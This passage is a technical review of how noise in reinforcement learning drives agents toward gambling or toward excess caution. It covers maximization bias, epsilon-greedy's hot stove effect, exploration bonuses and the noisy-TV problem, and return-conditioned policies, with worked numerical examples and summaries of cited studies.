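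A network's errors can also be largest for reasons unrelated to randomness. In the curve-fitting example, they were largest where data were sparse. If an agent has rarely tried the safe path, it may overestimate that path most, which would make it more cautious.

Some algorithms weaken the link between noise and overestimation. Duan and colleagues train a critic to estimate the whole distribution of returns, and its updates to the average shrink as the estimated variance grows. In their analysis, the overestimate added by each update is divided by this variance. For the same error in the target, an action whose returns have a standard deviation of 20 gains a quarter as much overestimation per update as one with a standard deviation of 10. The smaller updates also correct the critic's existing errors more slowly.

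Fujimoto and colleagues warn that an actor that always outputs a single action can also become fragile by settling on a narrow peak in the critic's estimates. If the peak is an error, or if the true value falls off steeply around it, a small disturbance such as a gust of wind can ruin the result. They suggest training the critic on the average value of nearby actions, which favors actions that still work when slightly disturbed.

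### Learning from experience and from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns online tends to correct an overestimate by acting on it and seeing the losses, as with the bets in the previous section. This works poorly when losses are rare. Suppose crossing the ledge gives a reward of 1 each time, but one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall with a penalty of 2,000. The average result is about −1 per crossing. An agent that crosses 100 times has about a 90% chance of never falling, in which case all its data would make crossing look worth +1.

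During offline training, an agent cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. As Rawat explains, the learner receives a fixed log of past decisions and cannot change the actions that produced it. The agent can therefore come to prefer an overrated action without ever testing it.

Suppose a log contains 25 results for each bet in the previous section's table. An offline Q-learning agent that fits this log keeps the same overestimates however long it trains, so on average it continues to prefer the states with noisier bets.

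The problem is worse for actions that are missing from the log. Suppose an agent learns to drive from records of careful drivers who never overtake on blind bends. The critic has to estimate the value of overtaking there from data on other situations. If the estimate is too high, the actor becomes more likely to overtake, the critic includes the inflated value in its targets, and the log contains no crashes that would correct it.

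In this example, the error makes the agent favor an unfamiliar action, but unfamiliar actions aren't always risky. If the log came from reckless drivers, staying behind the other car might be the unfamiliar choice, and the same error could make the agent safer. Fixed datasets are most likely to cause unintended risk-taking when the people or programs that produced them avoided danger.

### What experiments have measured

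Few experiments measure overestimation and risk-taking together. Recent work often varies the noise but mainly measures the error in the value estimates.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* found that noisier estimates led to larger overestimates in a small test environment. With the maximum gradually phased out during training, noise still inflated the early value estimates, but the estimates later settled at the same level as SARSA's. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) tested existing algorithms while varying the randomness of rewards and the number of actions. Most overestimated the best action's value, but two underestimated it.

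*Hybrid TD3* (2026) studied tasks that combine discrete choices with continuous actions, under heavy randomization. Its theory includes a bias of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, which matches the previous section's figure for two equally good actions. In the experiments, value errors diverged in methods based on SAC but stayed small in methods based on TD3, the two-critic algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues. *Hybrid TD3* presents this as indirect evidence that controlling variance matters more when noise is greater.

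Özalp's results are more directly about how the agent behaves. His algorithm lowers the value of actions whose next-step outcomes are uncertain, and he reports that this reduces overestimation and leads to risk-averse behavior in random environments. But this result doesn't show that overestimation had made the agent seek risk, because a penalty on uncertainty would make an agent more cautious even if its original estimates were accurate.

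The most direct evidence still comes from small problems with a table of values, such as Sutton and Barto's simulation, in which the agent repeatedly chose to enter a losing state with noisy rewards. For deep networks, there is separate evidence that they overestimate values, that the overestimates can damage their policies, and that noise can make the errors larger. It is reasonable to infer that these effects combine to make deep agents gamble, but the experiments above do not test this directly.

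A direct test would vary only the spread of a risky route's outcomes, then measure how much a deep agent overestimates each route's value and how often it chooses the risky one. Replacing the agent's estimates with accurate values, as in the first section's example of the bet, would then show whether the errors caused the choice.

### Methods that avoid this mechanism

Some deep reinforcement learning algorithms do not use a maximum over value estimates in their targets. Korkmaz (2024) describes methods that adjust the policy directly as a separate family from Q-learning in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary policy-gradient method runs the current policy and makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected.

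Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually has a critic, which may bootstrap, but it estimates the average return of the current policy. Its estimates can be too high or too low, but its target has no maximum that would select the high ones. PPO's actor also learns from actions the agent has taken, whereas DDPG's actor can move toward an untried action because the critic overrates it.

PPO is also common in language-model training. So is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The overestimation described here therefore does not directly affect models trained with either method. It can affect language models trained with Q-learning or with an actor that learns to maximize a learned critic's estimates.

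## Why some learners become cautious instead

Noise can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that learns from its own choices stops trying options that have given low rewards, so it seldom corrects an estimate that was low only by chance. It therefore tends to undervalue noisy options and avoid them, even if its objective is risk-neutral.

### A learner that stops taking fair bets

*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) proves that ε-greedy, one of the simplest learning algorithms, becomes cautious in a bandit problem. In this problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, and its choices don't affect the payoffs those options offer later. ε-greedy records the average payoff of each option. In round t, it picks an option at random with probability εₜ and otherwise picks the one with the highest average.

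Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a bet whose reward ranges from −1 to 1, with a mean of 0. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either, yet the probability that an ε-greedy agent chooses the guaranteed 0 approaches one as the number of rounds grows.

Suppose εₜ is 1/t and the bet's average is below zero after ten rounds. The agent now takes the bet only when it explores and happens to pick it, which has a probability of 1/(2t). If the average stays below zero, the agent takes the bet only about 2.3 times on average between rounds 11 and 1,000, so it gets very little data to correct the low estimate. If the average were above zero instead, the agent would take the bet in almost every round, and the new results would correct the high estimate by pulling the average back toward zero and often below it.

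Haupt and Narayanan call an algorithm risk-averse if, in the long run, it picks the less risky of two options with the same mean more often than the riskier one. The less risky option is the one that second-order stochastically dominates the other, meaning that its expected utility is at least as high under every non-decreasing concave utility function and higher under at least one. Under a concave utility function, each extra unit of payoff adds no more utility than the last. An algorithm is perfectly risk-averse if the probability that it picks the least risky of the options with the highest mean approaches one.

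Their theorem says that ε-greedy is perfectly risk-averse under three conditions:

- The exploration rate εₜ falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. A rate of 1/t qualifies and 1/t² does not.
- One option always pays 0, and no other option has a higher mean.
- The payoffs of all other options follow symmetric, continuous distributions.

The proof also covers a bet that pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the algorithm's choices, so the result also holds for a choice between a sure payoff of 5 and a bet with mean 5.

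The proof tracks the running total of the bet's payoffs, which has the same sign as their average. When the total is above zero, it changes in almost every round. When it is below zero, it changes only with probability εₜ/2. The total crosses zero less often over time, so the last crossing was usually long ago. To be above zero now, the total must then have stayed there through a long series of fair bets. The probability of staying above zero for n bets is about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 bets and 0.56% for 10,000. The total is much more likely to stay below zero for the same number of rounds, because the agent takes few bets in that time.

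The average still approaches the true value of 0 because the agent never stops exploring entirely. But it is almost always slightly below 0, which is enough for a greedy agent to decline.

Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations to see how much the conditions matter, using an exploration rate of 1/t and 100 runs per test. The agent still mostly chose a sure 0.5 over a bet spread evenly between −1 and 2. It also preferred a sure 10 to a bet with a skewed, exponential payoff. They describe the two means as equal but give the exponential distribution a rate of 10, which would make its mean 0.1. This test is informative only if the mean was 10. When no good option was completely safe, the agent chose the options with narrower spreads more often, but not always.

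When the risky and safe options have equal means, this caution doesn't reduce the average reward, but it does when the risky option has the higher mean. In a simulation by Haupt and Narayanan, the agent could choose a bet that paid between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1, or a sure 0 or a sure −1. After 1,000 rounds, it still picked the sure 0 more than half the time, so it earned on average over 0.05 less per round than it would have by always taking the bet. The agent eventually learns to prefer the bet, because ε-greedy finds the option with the highest mean in the long run.

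The 2026 text revises *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, the source of the behavioral test in the first section. The theorems and corrections are the same, but the revision applies them mainly to recommender systems, which may stop showing products with noisy ratings. It also fixes the definition of risk aversion, in which the earlier text had reversed the dominance sign.

### The hot stove effect

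The underlying idea is older. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. They argued that people and organizations can appear to dislike risk simply because they repeat whatever has worked, which biases them against risky and unfamiliar options. Adapting slowly or imprecisely, or recalling past results less reliably, weakens this bias but also makes them stay longer with options that really are poor.

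Earlier theory assumed that the learner avoids an option completely after bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying the option less often is enough to make learners undervalue it on average. In one example, a learner tries a bet with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 twice. If the average result is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. On average, a first average of +1 then shrinks to 2/12, or about 0.17, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero.

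The error is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so with a standard deviation of 5 it is −0.705. Maximization bias also grows in proportion to noise, but it is positive.

Denrell proves that a similar bias arises when the learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new payoff. Q-learning with a constant learning rate does this when a choice leads to no further state. Bayesian methods help only partly. If learners start from a correct prior, their final beliefs equal the prior mean on average, but when payoffs and priors are normally distributed, most learners still end up below it. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse would therefore leave most learners too pessimistic if they tried promising options more often.

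### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan first correct the bias by reweighting the data. Their modified algorithm divides each payoff by the square root of the probability that the agent would choose that option in that round. Suppose the exploration rate in round 10,000 is about 0.011. An option the agent doesn't currently favor then has a probability of about 0.0055, so its payoff is multiplied by about 13.5.

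The square root makes the running total equally variable above and below zero. In each round, the agent takes the bet with probability p and adds a payoff with variance σ²/p, so the variance per round is p × σ²/p = σ² on both sides of zero. The total is then equally likely to be positive or negative in the long run, and the agent picks each option half the time.

This correction needs a lot of exploration. The theorem requires the agent to explore in round t with probability t^(−1/2 + κ), where κ is between 0 and 1/2. Both versions of the paper omit the exponent's first minus sign, but the probability would exceed one without it, and the simulations use t^(−0.49). At that rate, the agent makes about 210 random choices in the first 10,000 rounds, compared with about 10 at a rate of 1/t. The proof covers only two options with mean 0, one of which has a certain payoff. In simulations, the correction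 also worked for two uncertain options with a mean of 0.5, but the agent became cautious again when it explored at a rate of 1/t or had a third, worse option.

Dividing by p itself would make the estimate unbiased, but in a simulation this made the agent prefer the bet. The variance per round is then σ²/p, which is very large when the agent rarely takes the bet. The running total therefore never stays negative for long and is positive most of the time.

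The second correction adds an optimism term to each option's average:

score = average + ρ √(log t / N)

Here N is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and ρ sets the strength of the optimism. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the agent has tried the bet 10 times, with an average payoff of −0.5, and has taken the sure payment of 0 the other 990 times. With ρ = 2, the bet scores −0.5 + 1.66 = 1.16 and the sure payment scores 0.17, so the agent tries the bet again. The difference between the bonuses shrinks as the numbers of tries become more equal.

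This makes the agent risk-neutral for any number of equally good options, provided ρ is large enough. In the simulations, ρ = 2 worked, while ρ = 0.02 left the agent cautious. Optimism about rarely tried options can therefore restore the intended risk neutrality, and removing it would make such an agent avoid fair bets. The bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an option, so a sure payment gets the same bonus as a bet the agent has tried equally often.

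### How the same data can cause both errors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain how underestimation and overestimation can both occur. If an agent tries an option more often after good results, that option's average is too low in expectation. Selecting the option with the highest average then pushes the reported value up, so the net error can be positive or negative.

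For a single option, the bias is

E[average] − true mean = −Cov(average, N) / E[N]

The covariance is positive if options with lucky results get more tries. The formula holds because the expected total payoff equals the true mean times the expected number of tries. In Denrell's example, N is 12 or 3 with equal probability, so its mean is 7.5. The covariance is about 1.06, which gives the bias of −0.141.

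Suppose Denrell's learner can choose between this bet and a sure 0, and it values the choice at the higher of its two estimates. Its estimate of the bet averages −0.14, but the higher of that estimate and 0 averages about +0.10. Both options have a true value of 0, so the learner undervalues the bet and overvalues the state that offers the choice. If it bootstraps from the higher estimate, it will give up some reward to reach that state.

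The learner's results affect how often it tries the bet, and this reduces the overestimate, as van Hasselt noted of ε-greedy sampling in Q-learning. If the learner had tried the bet a fixed seven or eight times, the higher estimate would have averaged about 0.15 or 0.14. The learner's sampling therefore removes about 30% of the error.

Shin and colleagues confirmed the downward bias in simulations with three options, 200 rounds and 10,000 repetitions. All three averages were too low under a greedy rule and under two common exploration methods, one of which uses an optimism bonus much like Haupt and Narayanan's. So an agent whose averages are too low can still choose neutrally among equally good options, whereas the agent with unbiased estimates gambled, which shows that the average bias of an estimate is not enough to predict an agent's attitude to risk.

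### Which effect prevails

The balance depends on how the agent collects data and what it does with the estimates. The table compares the learners discussed so far.

| Learner | Options that get new data | Bootstraps from a maximum | Replays old data | Observed or proven effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy in a bandit problem | Mostly the one that looks best | No | No | Avoids fair bets |
| Q-learning in roulette | All of them equally | Yes | No | Overvalues betting |
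| Q-learning in Sutton and Barto's task | Mostly the one that looks best | Yes | No | Enters the losing state too often |
| DQN in Atari games | Mostly the one that looks best | Yes | Yes | Overestimates values; attitude to risk not measured |

An agent is most likely to become cautious when it chooses between a safe option and a single noisy one, explores little, and uses its value estimates only for that choice. It is more likely to gamble when a choice leads to a state with many noisy actions. Bad luck with some of those actions makes the agent neglect them, but it barely changes the maximum value estimate, which depends on the actions that have produced high rewards.

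Sutton and Barto's task includes both effects, and the effect of taking the maximum was stronger, at least within the length of the simulation. Van Hasselt's second experiment suggests the same. An agent had to cross a small grid, and each step before the end gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal chance, an average of −1. At the goal, any action gave a reward of 5 and ended the task. Even with ε-greedy exploration, Q-learning received much less reward per step than Double Q-learning. Every step before the last had the same distribution of rewards, so the lower average means that the Q-learning agent took more of these steps before it finished.

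DQN stores past steps and replays them many times in training, which gives it no new evidence about a neglected action. An action that lost on its only three tries will keep looking bad however often the agent replays them. Denrell and March found that poor recall weakens the hot stove effect, which suggests that replay could preserve caution. But replay also keeps lucky results in the data, and a training target that takes the maximum over actions can pass their inflated values to earlier states.

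The theorem doesn't show what happens in deep networks, where updating the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for others. The closest evidence is Delétang and colleagues' slightly risk-averse agent, described in the first section. They suspect that noisy exploration caused the risk aversion, which would be consistent with the hot stove effect, but they did not vary the exploration to test this.

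## How exploration bonuses reward gambling

Optimism can correct the caution described in the previous section, but it can also make an agent gamble. Many algorithms add an exploration bonus to an option's reward or value to draw the agent toward options it knows little about. The agent takes unintended risks if the bonus measures how much outcomes vary instead of how little the agent knows, or if the bonus still influences its choices after training.

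### Why designers make agents optimistic

Most bonuses follow a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. *EUBRL* (2025) describes the usual approach, which adds the agent's uncertainty directly to the reward. In the upper-confidence version, the agent picks the option with the highest score:

score = average + c × s/√N

As in the previous section's optimism term, N is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and the constant c sets the strength of the optimism. The symbol s is the standard deviation of the option's results, so s/√N is the typical error in their average. Many algorithms replace c × s with a fixed number β, which gives a bonus of β/√N. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) notes that bonuses of this form balance exploration and reward almost optimally in problems small enough for a table of values, even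 highly random ones.

This kind of optimism serves a risk-neutral objective because the agent can use the information later. For example, an agent might choose, in each of 100 rounds, between playing a machine and taking a sure 0. The machine is equally likely to pay +0.5 on every play or −0.6 on every play, and the agent doesn't know which. A single play loses 0.05 on average. But if the first play pays +0.5, the agent can keep playing and earn 50 in total, and if it pays −0.6, the agent can stop. Trying the machine therefore earns (50 − 0.6)/2 = 24.7 on average. A second machine pays +0.5 or −0.6 at random on each play, with equal chance, and the agent already knows this. Its first play has the same distribution of outcomes, but the agent learns nothing from it, and playing all 100 rounds loses 5 on average.

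In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) makes an agent seek this first kind of risk. The agent adds variance/(2τ) to the mean, as in the formula of Delétang and colleagues from the first section, but here the variance measures the agent's uncertainty about the environment, not the spread of the payoffs. A smaller τ makes the agent more optimistic. For Murphy's slot machine, this bonus would almost disappear after 100 pulls, even though single payouts would vary as much as before.

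Van Hasselt points out that deliberate optimism also differs from Q-learning's overestimation. In his roulette experiment, the starting estimate of $0 for every bet was optimistic, yet Q-learning's estimates were still several dollars or more after 100,000 trials. An upper-confidence bonus of two standard errors on a single-number bet would have shrunk to about 4 cents by then. Double Q-learning can start with high values to encourage exploration and still avoid Q-learning's bias.

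### When the bonus measures spread

The table compares two bonuses for an agent choosing between a sure payoff of 0 and a bet with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. One is a simplified count bonus of 1/√N, and the other is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the payoff. The comparison assumes that the agent's average for the bet equals the true mean and that the sure payoff gets no bonus.

| Tries of the bet | Score with a bonus of 1/√N | Score with a bonus of 0.2 × standard deviation |
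|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 400 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

An agent with the count bonus stops taking the bet after about 100 tries, by which time it has lost about 10 in expected reward. An agent with the spread bonus never stops, and loses an expected 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. It also accepts worse bets when they are noisier. If the standard deviation is 5, it will take a bet with a mean as low as −1.

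Even a correct bonus keeps an agent at a noisy bet for longer, because noise slows learning. With a bonus of s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the payoff and N is the number of tries, a bet with mean −0.1 stays attractive for 100 tries if s is 1, but for 2,500 if s is 5. An agent that explores correctly may therefore look like a gambler in a behavioral test early in training. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to check whether the agent's preference for the bet fades as it gathers data.

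Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Designers can mistake this distribution, which describes how random the returns are, for the agent's uncertainty about the average. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that this mistake can cause unlimited losses.

Their agent uses Thompson sampling, a method that draws one plausible value for each option from the agent's beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. It can choose a coin flip that pays 1 or 0, or a sure payment of 1 − ε, where ε is between 0 and 0.5. The agent already knows both payoff distributions, so correct Thompson sampling always takes the sure payment. If the agent draws from the payoff distributions instead, the coin flip comes up as 1 half the time and beats 1 − ε. The expected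 loss over T rounds is then at least

½ × (½ − ε) × T

With ε = 0.1, the agent turns down a sure reward of 0.9 in half of all rounds and takes a gamble worth 0.5 on average instead. This lowers its expected total reward by 200 over 1,000 rounds. More data cannot help, because the agent has nothing left to learn.

The same mistake would make an agent keep choosing the bet with mean −0.1 about 46% of the time. If the agent instead sampled from its belief about the mean, it would choose the bet less often as it gathered data. The lemma describes a worst case for one misuse of the distribution, which distributional methods avoid when they choose actions by the average of the estimated returns.

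Some algorithms add both kinds of uncertainty. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2024) argues that this leads to excessive risk-taking because only one of the two shrinks during training. If a bonus adds the two standard deviations with equal weight, randomness that the agent cannot reduce makes up about 91% of the bonus after 100 tries of the bet.

Another remedy keeps the estimated spread but varies the agent's attitude to it. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) describes *Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho and colleagues, 2023) as randomizing the risk criterion to avoid biased optimism. If the agent draws a number uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2 in each round and adds that multiple of the standard deviation to its value estimate, it favors spread as often as it avoids it. It still takes the bet with mean −0.1 whenever the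 number is above 0.1, which happens a quarter of the time. The losses end only when the range shrinks until every number is below 0.1. Akgül and colleagues also mention methods that move from seeking risk to avoiding it during training. This removes the gambling, but if the objective is risk-neutral, the shift should stop at neutrality.

### The noisy-TV problem

Curiosity methods reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts poorly. This works well if the predictions improve with practice, but some things remain unpredictable. If a pixel on a screen is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. The agent therefore keeps earning the bonus and can get stuck in front of the screen.

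Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. The paper distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on itself, for example with a remote control. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the same confusion to some intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses that come from the agent's own learning rather than from the task.

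*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several methods in an environment that mixed predictable and random cells. A 1991 method that uses the raw prediction error as its bonus failed completely, as did random network distillation (RND) when given the screen's pixels. RND trains one network to copy the output of a fixed network with random weights, and gives a bonus where the copy is poor. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so the error should vanish as states become familiar. But each visit to a random cell produced a new image, which kept the bonus high. The strongest comparison method without the paper's learned critic avoided this failure, but only 52.8% of its late exploration was in the predictable region.

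A natural remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, since predictions of a random pixel don't improve in the long run, but improvement is hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* also tested an early method that rewards the reduction in error after a single training update. It found that this method gave false rewards on noisy cells, because an update can reduce the error on one random image without improving the next prediction.

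Curiosity becomes risk-seeking when an action makes both the observations and the rewards unpredictable, as playing a slot machine does. If watching a noisy screen always earns exactly 0 from the task, it wastes the agent's time but doesn't make its return vary. With a slot machine, if the agent also has to predict the machine's payoff, the average squared error of the best prediction is the payoff's variance. A curiosity bonus can therefore accidentally create the preference for variance that the designer deliberately gave the fourth agent in the first section's table.

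*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the problem can lie in the objective and not just in how an agent learns it. The environment is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display running, with random digits and colors that follow known rules, but never directly reveals whether the alarm will ring.

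They calculated that, for two intrinsic rewards based on prediction, the policies that earn the most are exactly those that skip inspection, for any discount factor below 1. Over any scoring period of at least 64 steps, a count-based bonus also favors skipping inspection. This bonus is 1/√(n + 1) for an observation that has appeared n times before, so varied observations earn more than repeated ones. One hundred appearances of a single label earn about 18.6 in total, while 25 appearances of each of four labels earn about 34.6.

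Counting therefore protects an agent from noise only if it counts bets rather than their outcomes. The number of times an agent has taken a bet rises with every attempt, whereas the number of times it has seen a particular random outcome rises more slowly. But the extra bonus per step from varied outcomes shrinks over time, and Viteri and colleagues find that the count bonus averages zero in the long run under every policy. The prediction rewards on the display, by contrast, never fade. The agent in this environment loses information instead of money, so the result is about poor exploration, not directly about gambling.

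### What noisy control tasks show

Two studies compared bonuses that ignore noise with methods designed to avoid it. In one, Malekzadeh and colleagues tested their method on two Atari games with rare rewards and a simulated highway where the reward penalized unsafe driving. The method chooses the action with the highest mean return minus variance. The variance comes from a return distribution that also reflects the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates. They compared this method with others that used only epistemic uncertainty, only aleatoric uncertainty, or a sum of the two. Their method earned the highest cumulative reward in all three environments, averaged over ten training runs. The purely epistemic method did much worse on the highway, which they attribute to its ignoring randomness in the traffic.

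Higher reward is consistent with less harmful risk-taking, but the experiments didn't measure how often each agent chose a risky action over a safe one. The rule also replaces risk-seeking with risk aversion. An agent that subtracts the full variance values a bet with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 at −0.5, so it declines the bet, which a risk-neutral agent should take. The experiments show that avoiding noise helped in these tasks, but they don't show that the agents became risk-neutral.

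Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, aim to keep an agent optimistic about unfamiliar actions while discouraging it from spending too long in noisy areas. They score an action by how likely its return is to fall below an optimistic estimate of its mean. In their version with bell curves, this probability depends on the ratio

2β × epistemic uncertainty / standard deviation of returns

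With β = 1 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.5, the score is 0.84 if the returns have a standard deviation of 1 and 0.60 if the standard deviation is 4. Noisier outcomes therefore make an unfamiliar action less attractive.

The test used GridChaos, a task in which an agent moves across a map and gets a reward of 100 only if it reaches a goal. Random disturbances push the agent around, more strongly in some quarters of the map than in others. The table gives the average return over five runs. Individual runs usually ended with a return near 0 or 100.

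| Disturbances | OVD-Explorer | Optimistic explorer that ignores noise | Learner without optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| None | 20.2 | 14.6 | 0 |

OVD-Explorer's advantage over an ordinary optimistic agent was much larger with noise than without it, as one would expect if noise misled the optimistic agent. But there were only five runs, so the 56-point gap amounts to about three more successful runs. In the four settings with the strongest noise around the goal, OVD-Explorer clearly beat the optimistic agent in two and roughly matched it in the other two.

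Liu and colleagues also examined the agent's estimates in one position. The actions on the left had more noise and more epistemic uncertainty, so ordinary optimism would have favored them, but Liu and colleagues' measure favored moving right. They suggest the optimistic agent may have become trapped in the noisy area, but don't report how much time it spent there.

Their results on simulated robots are less clear. Across five tasks, the optimistic explorer's average return was 34% lower than that of the same kind of learner without optimistic exploration when noise was added, and 11% lower when it wasn't. But one task, balancing a double pendulum, accounts for about 80% of the gap with noise. The optimistic explorer also did worse on four of the five tasks in both conditions, so noise cannot be the only reason it performed poorly.

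### Bonuses that remain after training

An agent can also keep gambling because its designer never removed the bonus. Fang and colleagues describe a common arrangement that replaces the reward r with

r + λb

where b is the bonus and λ its weight. The agent then learns a single action value from this sum and acts greedily on it. After training, the designer cannot recover the value of the task's reward from that one number, because it also contains the bonuses the agent received and expected to receive.

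This matters even for a bonus that shrinks correctly. If an agent adds 1/√N to the bet's average when choosing, it stops taking the bet after about 100 tries. If it adds the bonus to the reward instead and averages the results, its estimate still includes the large bonuses from the first few tries. After 100 tries, the bonuses average about 0.19 per try, so the bet looks worth +0.09. The estimate falls below zero only after about 370 tries. If training ends before then and the designer deploys the agent with its learned values fixed, it will take the bet every time. With a constant learning rate, the early bonuses would fade from the estimate sooner, but the estimate would still lag behind the current bonus.

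Bootstrapping makes a lasting bonus more harmful. With a discount factor of 0.99, a curiosity bonus of 0.05 per step adds 5 to the value of a place where the agent can keep collecting it indefinitely. The agent would give up almost 5 in task reward to stay there.

Fang and colleagues point out that RND's bonus has no well-defined rate of decay, because it depends on how quickly a neural network learns. Their alternative trains a network to predict random numbers that the algorithm generates for each state. The best prediction after n visits is the average of the n numbers drawn so far. One part of the bonus comes from the squared distance between this average and the true mean, which is σ²/n on average. The algorithm sets the variance σ², so random payoffs don't increase this part. A second part depends on how far the trained network is from the best prediction, so the total bonus falls at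 the intended rate only if the network learns well.

Other designers reduce the bonus on a schedule. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) trains agents to control power grids and adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty when comparing possible actions. The algorithm adjusts the bonus's weight so that, on average, the bonus makes up a set fraction of the estimated return, and it lowers that fraction as training proceeds. If the fraction stayed constant, the algorithm would raise the weight whenever the uncertainty fell, and the bonus would never shrink relative to the return.

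O'Donoghue's method returns to ordinary action values when no epistemic uncertainty remains and τ approaches zero. The value of τ matters because it also controls how randomly the agent acts. With τ = 0.1 and no uncertainty left, the agent would still choose the bet with mean −0.1 over the sure 0 about 27% of the time. At τ = 0.01, it would choose the bet less than once in 20,000 choices.

A more direct remedy is to use different policies for exploration and deployment. OVD-Explorer collects data with a policy that shifts the learned policy's actions toward more informative choices, but the learned policy itself has no exploration bonus for noise or novelty. The designer can deploy only the learned policy, which removes the bonus from the final choice of action. The learned policy can still take unintended risks if its value estimates are wrong for the reasons in earlier sections.

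### Measuring ignorance through disagreement

To reward only epistemic uncertainty, an algorithm must be able to measure it. Osband and colleagues train several networks on different random parts of the data and use the differences between the networks' estimates as a measure of this uncertainty. Before each run of the task, the agent picks one network at random, then takes the actions with the highest estimated value according to that network.

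Disagreement among the networks reflects ignorance of a bet's average payoff rather than noise in the payoffs. For the bet with standard deviation 1, if each network learns the average of a random half of 100 results, the networks' estimates differ by about 0.1, which is also the typical error in the full average. With 2,500 results, they differ by about 0.02. The payoffs vary just as much, but each network estimates only their mean, so the networks come to agree that the bet is bad.

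The networks may also disagree too little where data are missing. If an agent has never seen a reward, every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, leaving the agent no reason to explore. Osband and colleagues add a different fixed random function to each network. Training cancels out these functions where there are data, but the networks continue to disagree elsewhere.

When agents had to cross a chain of states to find a reward, this method learned much faster than an agent with a bonus of β/√N, even though the researchers gave the β/√N agent exact visit counts and tried many values of β. They suggest that count bonuses spread uncertainty inefficiently across many steps. Counts can also be a poor guide to what matters, since a state may look new even when the agent already knows what to do there.

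Some uncertainty measures with a Bayesian justification don't shrink as they should when data accumulates. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, gives a range of predictions that some researchers have used as a measure of uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that this range can stay the same even if the agent sees every piece of data many times. In their example with two coin-flip rewards, an agent that samples from dropout keeps choosing the worse one in a fixed share of rounds forever, although it doesn't favor the option with more spread.

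Estimating uncertainty remains hard in deep reinforcement learning because training targets depend on other estimates and the data change as the policy changes (*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, 2025). *EUBRL* adds that an agent's reward estimates are least reliable where its uncertainty is highest. Its method uses epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration while giving unreliable reward estimates less influence, and the paper proves nearly optimal limits on the reward lost during learning.

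A related idea has reached language models. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that learn from their own answers to questions without known solutions. It gives a bonus to uncommon answers:

bonus = (1 − share of attempts with this answer) × (1 − uncertainty)

An answer that appears in 10% of attempts gets a bonus of 0.81 if its uncertainty is 0.1, but only 0.09 if its uncertainty is 0.9. This keeps the model from getting a large bonus for answers that are rare only because they are noisy. Unlike the other bonuses in this section, this one falls as uncertainty rises, so it encourages variety among low-uncertainty answers but does little to encourage exploration of uncertain ones.

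## How agents that learn from the best outcomes mistake luck for skill

An agent can learn to gamble even without an exploration bonus or an inflated value estimate. Some methods train the agent to act as it did in the past runs that ended best. If those runs ended well partly by luck, the agent can't count on the same result when it repeats their actions. More data doesn't correct this error, because the error comes from how the method selects runs, not from noise in an estimate.

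### Requesting a return

A return-conditioned policy is a network trained on a log of past runs to predict the action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. At deployment, the designer requests a high return, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts for that return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods have stable training objectives and avoid the problems of bootstrapping. They also take no maximum over noisy value estimates, so maximization bias doesn't arise.

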